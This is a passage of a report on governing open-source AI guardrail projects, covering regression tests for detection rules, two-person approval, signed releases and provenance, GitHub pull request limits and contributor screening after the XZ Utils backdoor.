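A pull request that changes both a rule and its tests can pass because the two now agree, even if the tool protects people less. Some test changes are legitimate, such as correcting a wrong label or accounting for a feature that works differently on another system. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a volunteer-run collection of rules for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites, allows such exceptions. *Go-FTW*, the guide to the project's testing program, explains how users can skip a test or force its result, and asks them to add a comment giving the reason.

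A comment helps later readers, but the person who wants the exception can write it, so a safety project should also require a second person to approve any change that removes, relabels or skips a case or lowers a minimum result. The approver should not be the person who wrote the rule that the case tests. Zhou recommends dividing responsibility for tests among developers, independent validators and subject experts. Small projects may not have enough people for three roles, but two maintainers can approve each other's test changes.

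Contributors should submit test changes separately where possible. If a rule and its tests have to change together, maintainers can also run the old tests on the new version. Any failures show what the project is giving up, and the second person can decide whether the explanation is good enough.

Maintainers should also compare how many tests ran. In one example from the Go-FTW guide, a user requests the tests for a single rule. The program runs six tests, skips 3,322 and ends its output with "All tests successful!" That message is accurate, since the user asked for only those tests, but it could easily reassure a maintainer who expected the full set to run.

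### What it costs

Testing a simple rule takes very little time. In another example in the guide, Go-FTW runs 2,354 tests in about 19 seconds, or 8 milliseconds each. A guardrail that relies on a language model is slower. If a project adds 2,000 harmless cases to the 2,000 attacks and runs both versions five times on each, it needs 40,000 decisions. At one second each, these take about 11 hours if run one at a time, or 33 minutes if run 20 at a time.

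Reviewers' time may be harder to find. In the worked example, someone would have to read 60 newly missed attacks, which would take two hours at two minutes each. That is a lot for a volunteer with 20 other pull requests to review. Most of these attacks were in one group, though, so a reviewer might find a common cause after reading the first few and send the change back.

Projects can save money by storing the old version's results instead of rerunning it each time, but this is risky if the guardrail uses a model hosted by another company. Chishti and colleagues saw code from one Claude model pass all their tests one day and fail a test of safe encoding the next, although the model's name had not changed. They suspected an unannounced change by the provider. The single failure could also have been ordinary variation, but the stored result would have been a poor guide either way. Running both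 versions at about the same time is safer.

Retesting only borderline cases, which the old version barely got right, would also save money, but it would miss some losses. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence only partly explained which answers went wrong after an update, and explained less on harder tasks. A better way to save money is to skip the full test for changes that can't affect detection, such as spelling corrections in comments. For other changes, a project could run a few hundred varied cases on every pull request and the full set before each release. If the full set then reveals a loss, someone has to work out which merged change caused it.

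### Practice in existing projects

CRS comes close to testing every rule separately. According to OWASP CRS's *Contribution Guidelines*, each rule should come with positive tests, which check that it detects the attacks it targets, and negative tests, which check that it ignores legitimate requests. One negative test sends the words "ping pong tables", which a badly written rule might match as the computer command "ping". The tests run automatically, as OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* explains. Andrew Howe, answering Bullut (2025) on the project's mailing list, wrote that both main versions had positive and negative tests for "every" rule, but he put an asterisk after "every", so there are apparently some exceptions.

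In its normal mode, Go-FTW checks whether the intended rule matched a request. If that rule stops working, the test fails even if another rule matches the same attack. This avoids the problem of CodeRabbit blocking a change for the wrong reason. Guardrail developers could do the same by recording which check flagged each attack.

These tests show that a rule handles the examples someone wrote for it, but they don't measure what share of attacks the whole set catches. CRS has a larger test for false positives. It sends ordinary text, by default from a collection of English news, and counts how much of it each rule would block. According to the guide, a rule with few false positives on such text may still cause many on a website that contains programming code. Go-FTW's documentation describes no similar large-scale test for missed attacks. Realistic attacks are much harder to collect than ordinary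 text, but without such a test the project can measure false positives more thoroughly than losses of protection.

CRS has also published a good example of how to explain a decision not to catch something. *False Negatives, False Positives* (Michela, 2025) describes a report of suspected attacks that CRS had failed to stop. They were hidden in the part of a web request that identifies the user's browser. Michela wrote two simple rules that caught every request she tried, but those requests came from the same report. A more experienced colleague then worked with 508 requests from the reporter's logs. When he extended four existing rules to cover that part of the request and used a stricter setting than the default, CRS caught 82%, but it also flagged harmless requests.

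The team decided not to change the rules because the suspected attacks seemed to be random text that would not have worked on any real system, and the benefit did not justify the new false positives. Michela adds that CRS generally prefers a reasonable number of false positives to missed attacks, and that administrators who are worried about this attack can write their own rule. Her explanation is clear enough for an outsider to disagree with, but it would have been better if she had included the false positive rate.

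Apache SpamAssassin relies more on measured rates. Its *Rules Project* page, which is marked as out of date, gives the criteria that a new rule had to meet in 2005. The rule had to match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of legitimate mail, and spam had to make up at least 95% of its matches. Developers could vote to include a rule that fell short. SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a nightly program that selects which rules to publish using the previous day's accuracy figures, with exceptions for some types of rule.

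AI safety projects could learn from how SpamAssassin collects its data, but should not copy the 0.25% minimum. That minimum makes sense for spam, where a rule that matches almost nothing slows the filter down for little benefit. A guardrail's rule against requests for nerve agents might match one message in ten million and still be its most important rule. Abbas and colleagues similarly argue that when AI systems are made faster, a tiny average loss of accuracy can still be harmful if it falls on rare but severe cases.

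The AI safety tools have simpler requirements. garak's guide suggests trying out a new detector with a blank model and a blank probe. This confirms that the detector runs, but not that it recognises a harmful answer. AVISE is another open-source tool that tests the security of AI systems. Its guide, *Contributing a Security Evaluation Test*, requires every existing test to pass, as garak does, but only asks contributors to "consider adding tests" for new evaluations. A change that lowers the detection rate would still meet these rules, and Microsoft's 80% coverage requirement, if no test covers the cases that are no longer detected.

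This gap exists partly because realistic attacks on AI systems are harder to collect than spam, which arrives in everyone's inbox, and some are too dangerous to publish. A fairly easy first step for scanner projects would be to save a few thousand answers from several models, have people label the harmful ones, and run the old and new detectors on them whenever someone proposes a change. Because the answers are saved, the test needs no live model unless the detector itself uses one. Testing a change to the simulated attacks would still require a live model, preferably one the project can download and keep unchanged.

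## Rules for review, contributor access and release

A regression test protects users only if the project acts on the result. If one maintainer can merge a new threshold without running the test, or approve their own changes to the test, users still depend on that person's care and honesty. Rules for approval and release can reduce this dependence, but every rule adds work for people with little time.

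Two published standards offer a starting point. The *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sorts 64 requirements into three levels. Level 1 applies to every project, Level 2 to code projects with at least two maintainers and a few regular users, and Level 3 to code projects with many regular users. The other standard is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's *Source* grades how a project manages its source code, from keeping a record of every version (Level 1) to requiring two trusted people to agree to every change (Level 4).

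### Who has to approve a change

Requiring a second approval stops one careless, deceived or hostile maintainer from weakening a tool alone. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted 24 pull requests that the Jia Tan account merged into XZ Utils without anyone else reviewing them. Most were probably harmless, but the project did not require a second person to approve them.

The two standards differ in how many people must approve a change:

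| Standard | A maintainer's own change | An outsider's change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF, Levels 1 and 2 | No separate approval | No separate approval |
| OpenSSF, Level 3 | One other person | One person |
| SLSA, Level 4 | One other trusted person | Two trusted people |

SLSA counts a maintainer who writes a change as one of the two people who agree to it. An outsider who writes a change doesn't count, so two maintainers have to review it. This means that someone who secretly controls both an outsider's account and a maintainer's still needs a second maintainer to review the change.

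Two people other than the author should approve any change to a guardrail's detection rules, thresholds, training examples, sample configurations or tests, even if the author is a maintainer. SLSA would let a single reviewer approve a maintainer's change, but one reviewer can miss something, as Lasse Collin probably did with the change that disabled the XZ Utils sandbox. To keep the two approvers independent, the author shouldn't choose them, and each should record a decision before reading the other's.

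Suppose a project merges 60 changes a month, 12 of which affect protection, and a careful review takes 40 minutes. A second approval for those 12 would take eight hours a month, compared with 40 hours for all 60. GitHub lets a project limit the rule in this way by requiring approval from named people for particular files.

The evidence for a second approval is indirect, because the experiments that suggest another reviewer would catch more involved password flaws, not guardrails. A second approval also does little if the approver barely reads the change. Hamer and colleagues summarise a discussion among US government staff in which one participant said that nobody is really looking at open-source code. That is too sweeping, but the risk is real for any project that counts approvals without checking what the reviewers did.

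SLSA closes some gaps that a simple count of approvals would leave open. Reviewers must approve the final version of a change, including any edits the author makes during review. Approval for one branch of a project does not automatically carry over to another. Both standards require human approval, so an approval from GitHub's Copilot would not count.

Under one of SLSA's exceptions, a project may let a trusted automated program merge changes without two reviewers. SLSA gives Dependabot, which updates dependencies, as an example. This exception is reasonable for most software but risky for guardrails. If a guardrail gets some of its checks from another package, an update to that package can change what the guardrail catches. People should review test results and approve those updates themselves.

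### How the AI safety tools compare

NVIDIA promises that at least one maintainer will review each pull request to NeMo Guardrails. This meets the approval rule in OpenSSF's Level 3 if the reviewer did not write the change. Microsoft makes a similar promise for PyRIT and lets only members of its AI Red Team merge. For a volunteer's change, both promises are one approval short of SLSA's Level 4 unless a second maintainer reviews the change before merging it.

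The developers of garak write that they review "almost all" of the contributions they receive, which would be enough for Level 3 only if they never merge the ones they do not review. Inspect Evals instead requires contributors to get approval before they send code. This reduces the number of changes from strangers, but it does not determine how many people must approve each change.

A promise in a contribution guide is weaker than a setting that GitHub enforces. OpenSSF requires the version control system to block a merge until someone other than the author has approved it. A company that relies on one of these tools could ask the tool's maintainers whether GitHub enforces their review rule, who can approve changes to detection rules and tests, and who can publish a release. It should also ask whether any one person can both approve those changes and publish a release alone.

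### Asking what the new version will miss

Each approver should state in writing which attacks the old version caught that the new one misses. Braz and colleagues measured an eightfold rise in the odds of finding a flaw, which is some reason to expect this to help. It adds one line to the project's pull request form and takes each approver a few minutes if the test results are already attached.

Without results, the answer is little more than a guess, and busy people may start typing "none" out of habit. Maintainers can check for this by comparing past answers with the results of the next full test. If approvers answered "none" for several changes and the test then reveals a loss that one of those changes caused, the question has become a formality.

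Neither standard has an equivalent rule. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. OpenSSF's Level 3 requires a policy that major changes should add or update tests, but it does not specify what the tests must measure. A guardrail could therefore meet all 64 OpenSSF requirements and still catch fewer attacks with every release. This omission is reasonable in a standard written for all kinds of software, but safety tools need a rule of their own.

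Users also need to see the results. At Level 2 and above, OpenSSF requires each release to include a description of its functional and security changes. Maintainers could add to that description the old and new detection rates for each kind of harm, and the false positive rates.

### Release packages and publishing credentials

Reviewers approve source code, but users install a release package. In 2026, attackers uploaded LiteLLM and Guardrails AI packages that no reviewer had approved. A project can make this harder by having an automated system build every package from an approved commit and by not letting anyone upload a package from their own computer.

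OpenSSF's Level 2 requires maintainers to sign each release or provide a signed list of its files and their hashes (fingerprints of the files' contents). A signature lets users detect changes made to a package after the maintainer signed it. But Jia Tan's backdoored releases had genuine signatures, so users also need provenance, a signed record of the source and process that produced the package. OpenSSF accepts provenance as one way to meet its signing rule but does not require it.

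Some projects also make their builds reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical package. Lin and colleagues summarise a discussion in which industry practitioners disagreed about whether this is worthwhile. Some thought it achievable with enough work, while others saw no value in two identical outputs and preferred provenance. The work can be considerable, because even a timestamp can make two builds differ.

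A small Python project can get much of the benefit by comparing the files in the package with the approved source before publishing. The comparison should include the build and install scripts because, as one practitioner put it, "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." If a guardrail downloads its classifier separately, maintainers should also specify its exact version and treat a new version like a new threshold.

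If a release system stores a long-lived publishing credential, a thief who steals it can use it until someone cancels it. PyPI can instead give a project's automated release process a credential that expires within minutes. With this method, LiteLLM would not have needed the long-lived credentials stored in its system. It might not have stopped the attack on Guardrails AI, because a thief with an employee's GitHub token may be able to start the release process. Requiring a second person to approve each release would make that harder, although an urgent fix might have to wait until that person is available.

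OpenSSF's Level 1 already addresses part of this problem. It requires an additional login step, such as a code from a phone, for anyone who changes sensitive parts of the project. It also requires automated checks to keep an outsider's unreviewed code away from privileged credentials, a rule aimed at the kind of weakness attackers exploited in Trivy's automation. OpenSSF does not require credentials to expire, even at Level 3, which requires only a policy on storing, accessing and replacing them.

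These release rules have clearer support than the approval rules because the attacks of 2026 showed which weaknesses criminals used. But nobody can calculate from a few incidents how much each rule reduces the risk.

### Waiting before an upgrade

Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. A participant in the discussion reported by Hamer and colleagues described delays of a day to several weeks, which give the vendor time to fix a bad release before customers install it. The three days that PyPI suggests would have been long enough to avoid the malicious packages of 2026, but even four weeks would have been too short to avoid the XZ Utils backdoor.

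Waiting to upgrade is riskier for a guardrail than for most software, because the user also goes without the latest rules against new attacks. If everyone waited, problems would also take longer to find, though security researchers examine many packages as soon as they come out. A reasonable compromise is to wait about three days for ordinary releases and to run a fixed set of known attacks on both the old and new versions during that time. A user who needs an urgent fix could run the same attacks and upgrade at once, but should first confirm with the maintainers that the release is genuine.

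### Checking old work after trust breaks

If a contributor turns out to be hostile, or a thief takes over an account, the maintainers should withdraw the account's access and re-examine its earlier contributions. The kernel developers' review of the University of Minnesota's commits shows that re-examination can be worthwhile even if there was no sabotage. This rule also takes the most work to follow, since the kernel review took dozens of developers and Collin's review of Jia Tan's work took about two months.

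A guardrail project can reduce the work by measuring detection first. Maintainers could run the last release from before the person's first contribution, and each release since, on the same labelled cases. Any sudden fall in detection would show them where to look first. They should then read the person's changes to rules, thresholds, tests and release scripts. After that, they should read the changes the person approved, which are easy to forget because they are under someone else's name.

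This work is still needed after a project adopts stricter rules. Under SLSA, a project's claims about its review process apply only once the controls are in force, with "no claims" made about earlier versions. A guardrail that reaches Level 4 today could still contain a bad threshold that one person merged three years ago.

A project can respond to a problem much faster if it has a list of who can merge and approve changes, publish releases and edit the tests. At Level 2 and above, OpenSSF requires a public list of people with access to sensitive resources. Even a small project should keep one, since writing down five names takes almost no time.

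### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. In February 2026, it began letting projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people they have added to the repository. Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reports criticism that these options effectively block outside contributions and make it harder for newcomers to take part.

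In June, GitHub added a milder option that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, drafts do not count, but pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other access. Since August, an organisation has also been able to set a limit for all its repositories at once, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains.

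Since 28 October, a project has been able to automatically exempt people from the limit if their account has reached a certain age or if they have had a certain number of pull requests merged in that repository. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, describes these changes and argues that they address the volume of contributions but leave the problem of trust unsolved. The XZ Utils case supports this argument, because the Jia Tan account was three years old and well established when it published the backdoor, so neither the limit nor an exemption would have made a difference.

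The limits may still improve security indirectly by giving reviewers more time for each change. Maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew, two open-source projects, told GitHub that the limits made the workload easier to manage or review more appealing. But GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, and it gives no figures on whether reviewers catch more mistakes.

A safety project that exempts some contributors from a limit on open pull requests should base the exemption on merged work rather than account age, because merged work shows at least some familiarity with the project. Either kind of exemption should affect only that limit, and a change to a detection rule should need the same approvals whoever submits it.

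Since 29 June, projects have also been able to let only collaborators open issues. Guardrail projects should be reluctant to do this. Users already report false alarms far more often than missed attacks, and a project that closes its issues to the public would lose one of the few ways it might hear about a missed attack.

### False attribution and missing signatures

Maintainers often look at a newcomer's GitHub profile before deciding how closely to check their work, but a profile can include commits that the account's owner did not write. Git, the version control program that GitHub is built around, lets people enter any name and email address as the author of a commit, and GitHub uses the email address to decide which account gets the credit.

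In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues examined 50,328 widely used projects. For 7,546 of these, they had recent records of who uploaded each commit. In 85.9% of those 7,546, at least one upload came from an account other than the listed author or committer. This is normal when maintainers merge other people's work or use automated programs, so the figure is an upper limit on how many of these projects were exposed and does not mean that anyone had abused them.

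Commit signatures can help, but they are rare. In 72.1% of the projects, nobody had ever signed a commit, and 95.4% of the people who made commits had never signed one. Only 0.2% of the projects, about 100, had signatures on every commit. About 18% of the signatures that users made with PGP, by far the most common method, failed GitHub's check, usually because the user had not uploaded the matching key.

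Requiring signatures would make it harder to impersonate an established maintainer, but Jia Tan could have met the requirement as easily as anyone else. It therefore makes more sense to require signatures from the few people who can merge or publish than from every volunteer who corrects a typo.

False attribution also makes it harder to trace a contributor's changes after a breach of trust. OpenSSF's Level 1 requires a public record of who made each change, but in Git that record may contain only the author details the contributor typed. SLSA's Level 2 is more useful because it requires tamper-resistant evidence, recorded at the time, of who made each change. A project without such evidence should search its history by both the listed author and the account that opened or merged each pull request.

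### Screening contributors by their records

Nealon tested whether public records could reveal another contributor like Jia Tan, using data from XZ Utils and 19 other projects in which 1,996 people had written at least one pull request. Nealon ran two searches, one for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review, and one for people who had made an unusually large share of a project's changes in a short time.

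| Search | People flagged | Known attacker | Others, all with ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging their own work without review | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Large share of changes in a short time | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both searches combined | 6 | 1 | 5 |

One innocent person appeared in both searches. This contributor had recently become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person.

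Nealon considers the searches suitable for finding cases to investigate because each produced a short list. The first search wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the people who had written a pull request. But three in four of the people flagged by each search were innocent, and in the 19 projects other than XZ Utils, every flag was wrong. If 1,000 similar projects produced false alarms at the same rate, investigators would have to investigate about 250 innocent people. If the search also flagged one real attacker, only one flag in 251 would be correct.

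The study can't show how many attackers the searches would miss. It contained only one known attacker, and Nealon chose the filters after studying that person's behaviour. A search designed around one case will find that case, but it might miss an attacker who behaves differently.

Before filtering, the first search found 40 people who had merged at least one of their own pull requests without review. This suggests a simpler precaution, which is to stop everyone from merging their own work unreviewed. A project that did this wouldn't need to work out which of these people might be dangerous.

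Participants in the government discussion said that some organisations verify the identity of every maintainer of the open-source software they use, partly because one person can easily operate several false accounts. Others preferred to judge a project by its visible development record, since many open-source developers do not reveal who they are. OpenSSF leans towards checking identity. Level 3 requires a project to review people before giving them greater access, and OpenSSF recommends confirming, for example, that they belong to a known and trusted organisation.

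Such checks mostly burden people without a well-known employer and those with good reasons to use a pseudonym. A guardrail project might need people from both groups. For example, someone who helps it recognise threats from a violent political movement could be in danger if their name became public. Nealon likewise warns maintainers not to assume bad intent or discourage legitimate contributors who use an alias.

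Identity checks also don't stop a verified employee from acting dishonestly or losing control of an account. They are still somewhat useful for people who can publish releases, because a false identity is harder to maintain under scrutiny and a real name makes it easier to hold someone responsible. They are much less useful for people who only propose changes, because the project can test those changes directly.

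A project could therefore accept proposals under any name and check identity only before giving someone the power to approve changes or publish releases. Pseudonymous volunteers who decline the check could still write rules and review other people's work, but the project would miss out on some excellent maintainers.

### Projects with one maintainer

Many of these rules can be followed only if a second person is available. OpenSSF's Level 2 is for projects with at least two maintainers, but Level 3 applies to any code project with many regular users. A popular guardrail with one maintainer would therefore come under Level 3, even though that maintainer cannot independently approve their own changes.

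One solution is to pay an outside reviewer. If a guardrail has eight changes a month that affect detection, and each takes an hour to review at $100 an hour, the cost is $9,600 a year. That is a lot for a volunteer but very little for a group of companies that use the tool in their products. Practitioners in the discussion reported by Lin and colleagues wanted economic support for maintainers to help prevent another attack like the one on XZ Utils.

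Projects can also share reviewers. The maintainers of two small guardrails could approve each other's threshold changes, which would take some time but no money. Under SLSA, outsiders may review a change but only trusted people may approve it, so each project would have to formally authorise the other's maintainer to approve changes, but wouldn't need to let them publish releases.

Reviewers without a formal role can help too. Chiang argues that contributors should do more of the reviewing and testing, and that projects should recognise this work as a contribution. A volunteer who tests someone else's rule on 200 Swahili messages may help a guardrail project more than one who submits a new rule.

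Companies that depend on a guardrail could lend engineers for a few hours a month or test proposed versions on their own data. But a company that gets constant complaints about false alarms has a reason to favour a less strict filter, so its engineers should not be the only people who approve a higher threshold. Company support can also end suddenly, as may have happened to Guardrails AI when Harvey bought the start-up behind it. A written commitment for a fixed period would give maintainers more time to find a replacement.

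Some help already exists. Alpha-Omega funds open-source security, and the government participants cited its work with Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data tasks, as a success. OpenSSF's own projects can use Kusari Inspector, a supply-chain security tool, for free, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* reports that dozens of projects reached the OpenSSF baseline during the Security Slam 2026 event. This suggests that many projects can reach the baseline, at least with organised support.

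A maintainer who can't find a second reviewer could publish each proposed change with its test results and wait a week before merging it. This gives users a chance to object, but their silence doesn't amount to approval, as with the Debian OpenSSL change, which nobody objected to in advance.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

The two sets below are a synthesis of the evidence and of judgements about cost. They are not the recommendations of OpenSSF or SLSA.

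A small project should:

- require an additional login step for everyone with access, and publish through an automated process whose credentials expire within minutes;
- keep outsiders' unreviewed code away from all credentials;
- have someone other than the author approve every change to a rule, threshold, training example, sample configuration or test, or publish the change and wait a week if nobody is available;
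- run the old and new versions on a few hundred varied cases before merging such a change, and ask which attacks the new version misses;
- compare each release package with the approved source; and
- keep a list of everyone who can merge, publish or change the tests, and remove access that people no longer need.

A project that many companies rely on should do all of this and also:

- require two approvals from people other than the author for changes that affect protection, enforce this through GitHub's settings, and require a new review if the author edits the change;
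- use private test cases, set a minimum detection rate for each kind of harm, and have someone other than the rule's author approve changes to its tests;
- have a second person approve each release, and publish its provenance along with the old and new detection and false positive rates;
- prevent any one person from controlling the rules, their tests and the releases;
- check the identity of people who can approve or publish, while still accepting proposals from anyone;
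- re-examine a random sample of merged changes every year, including changes by long-standing maintainers; and
- decide in advance who will withdraw access, test old releases and inform users if a contributor or an account turns out to be untrustworthy.
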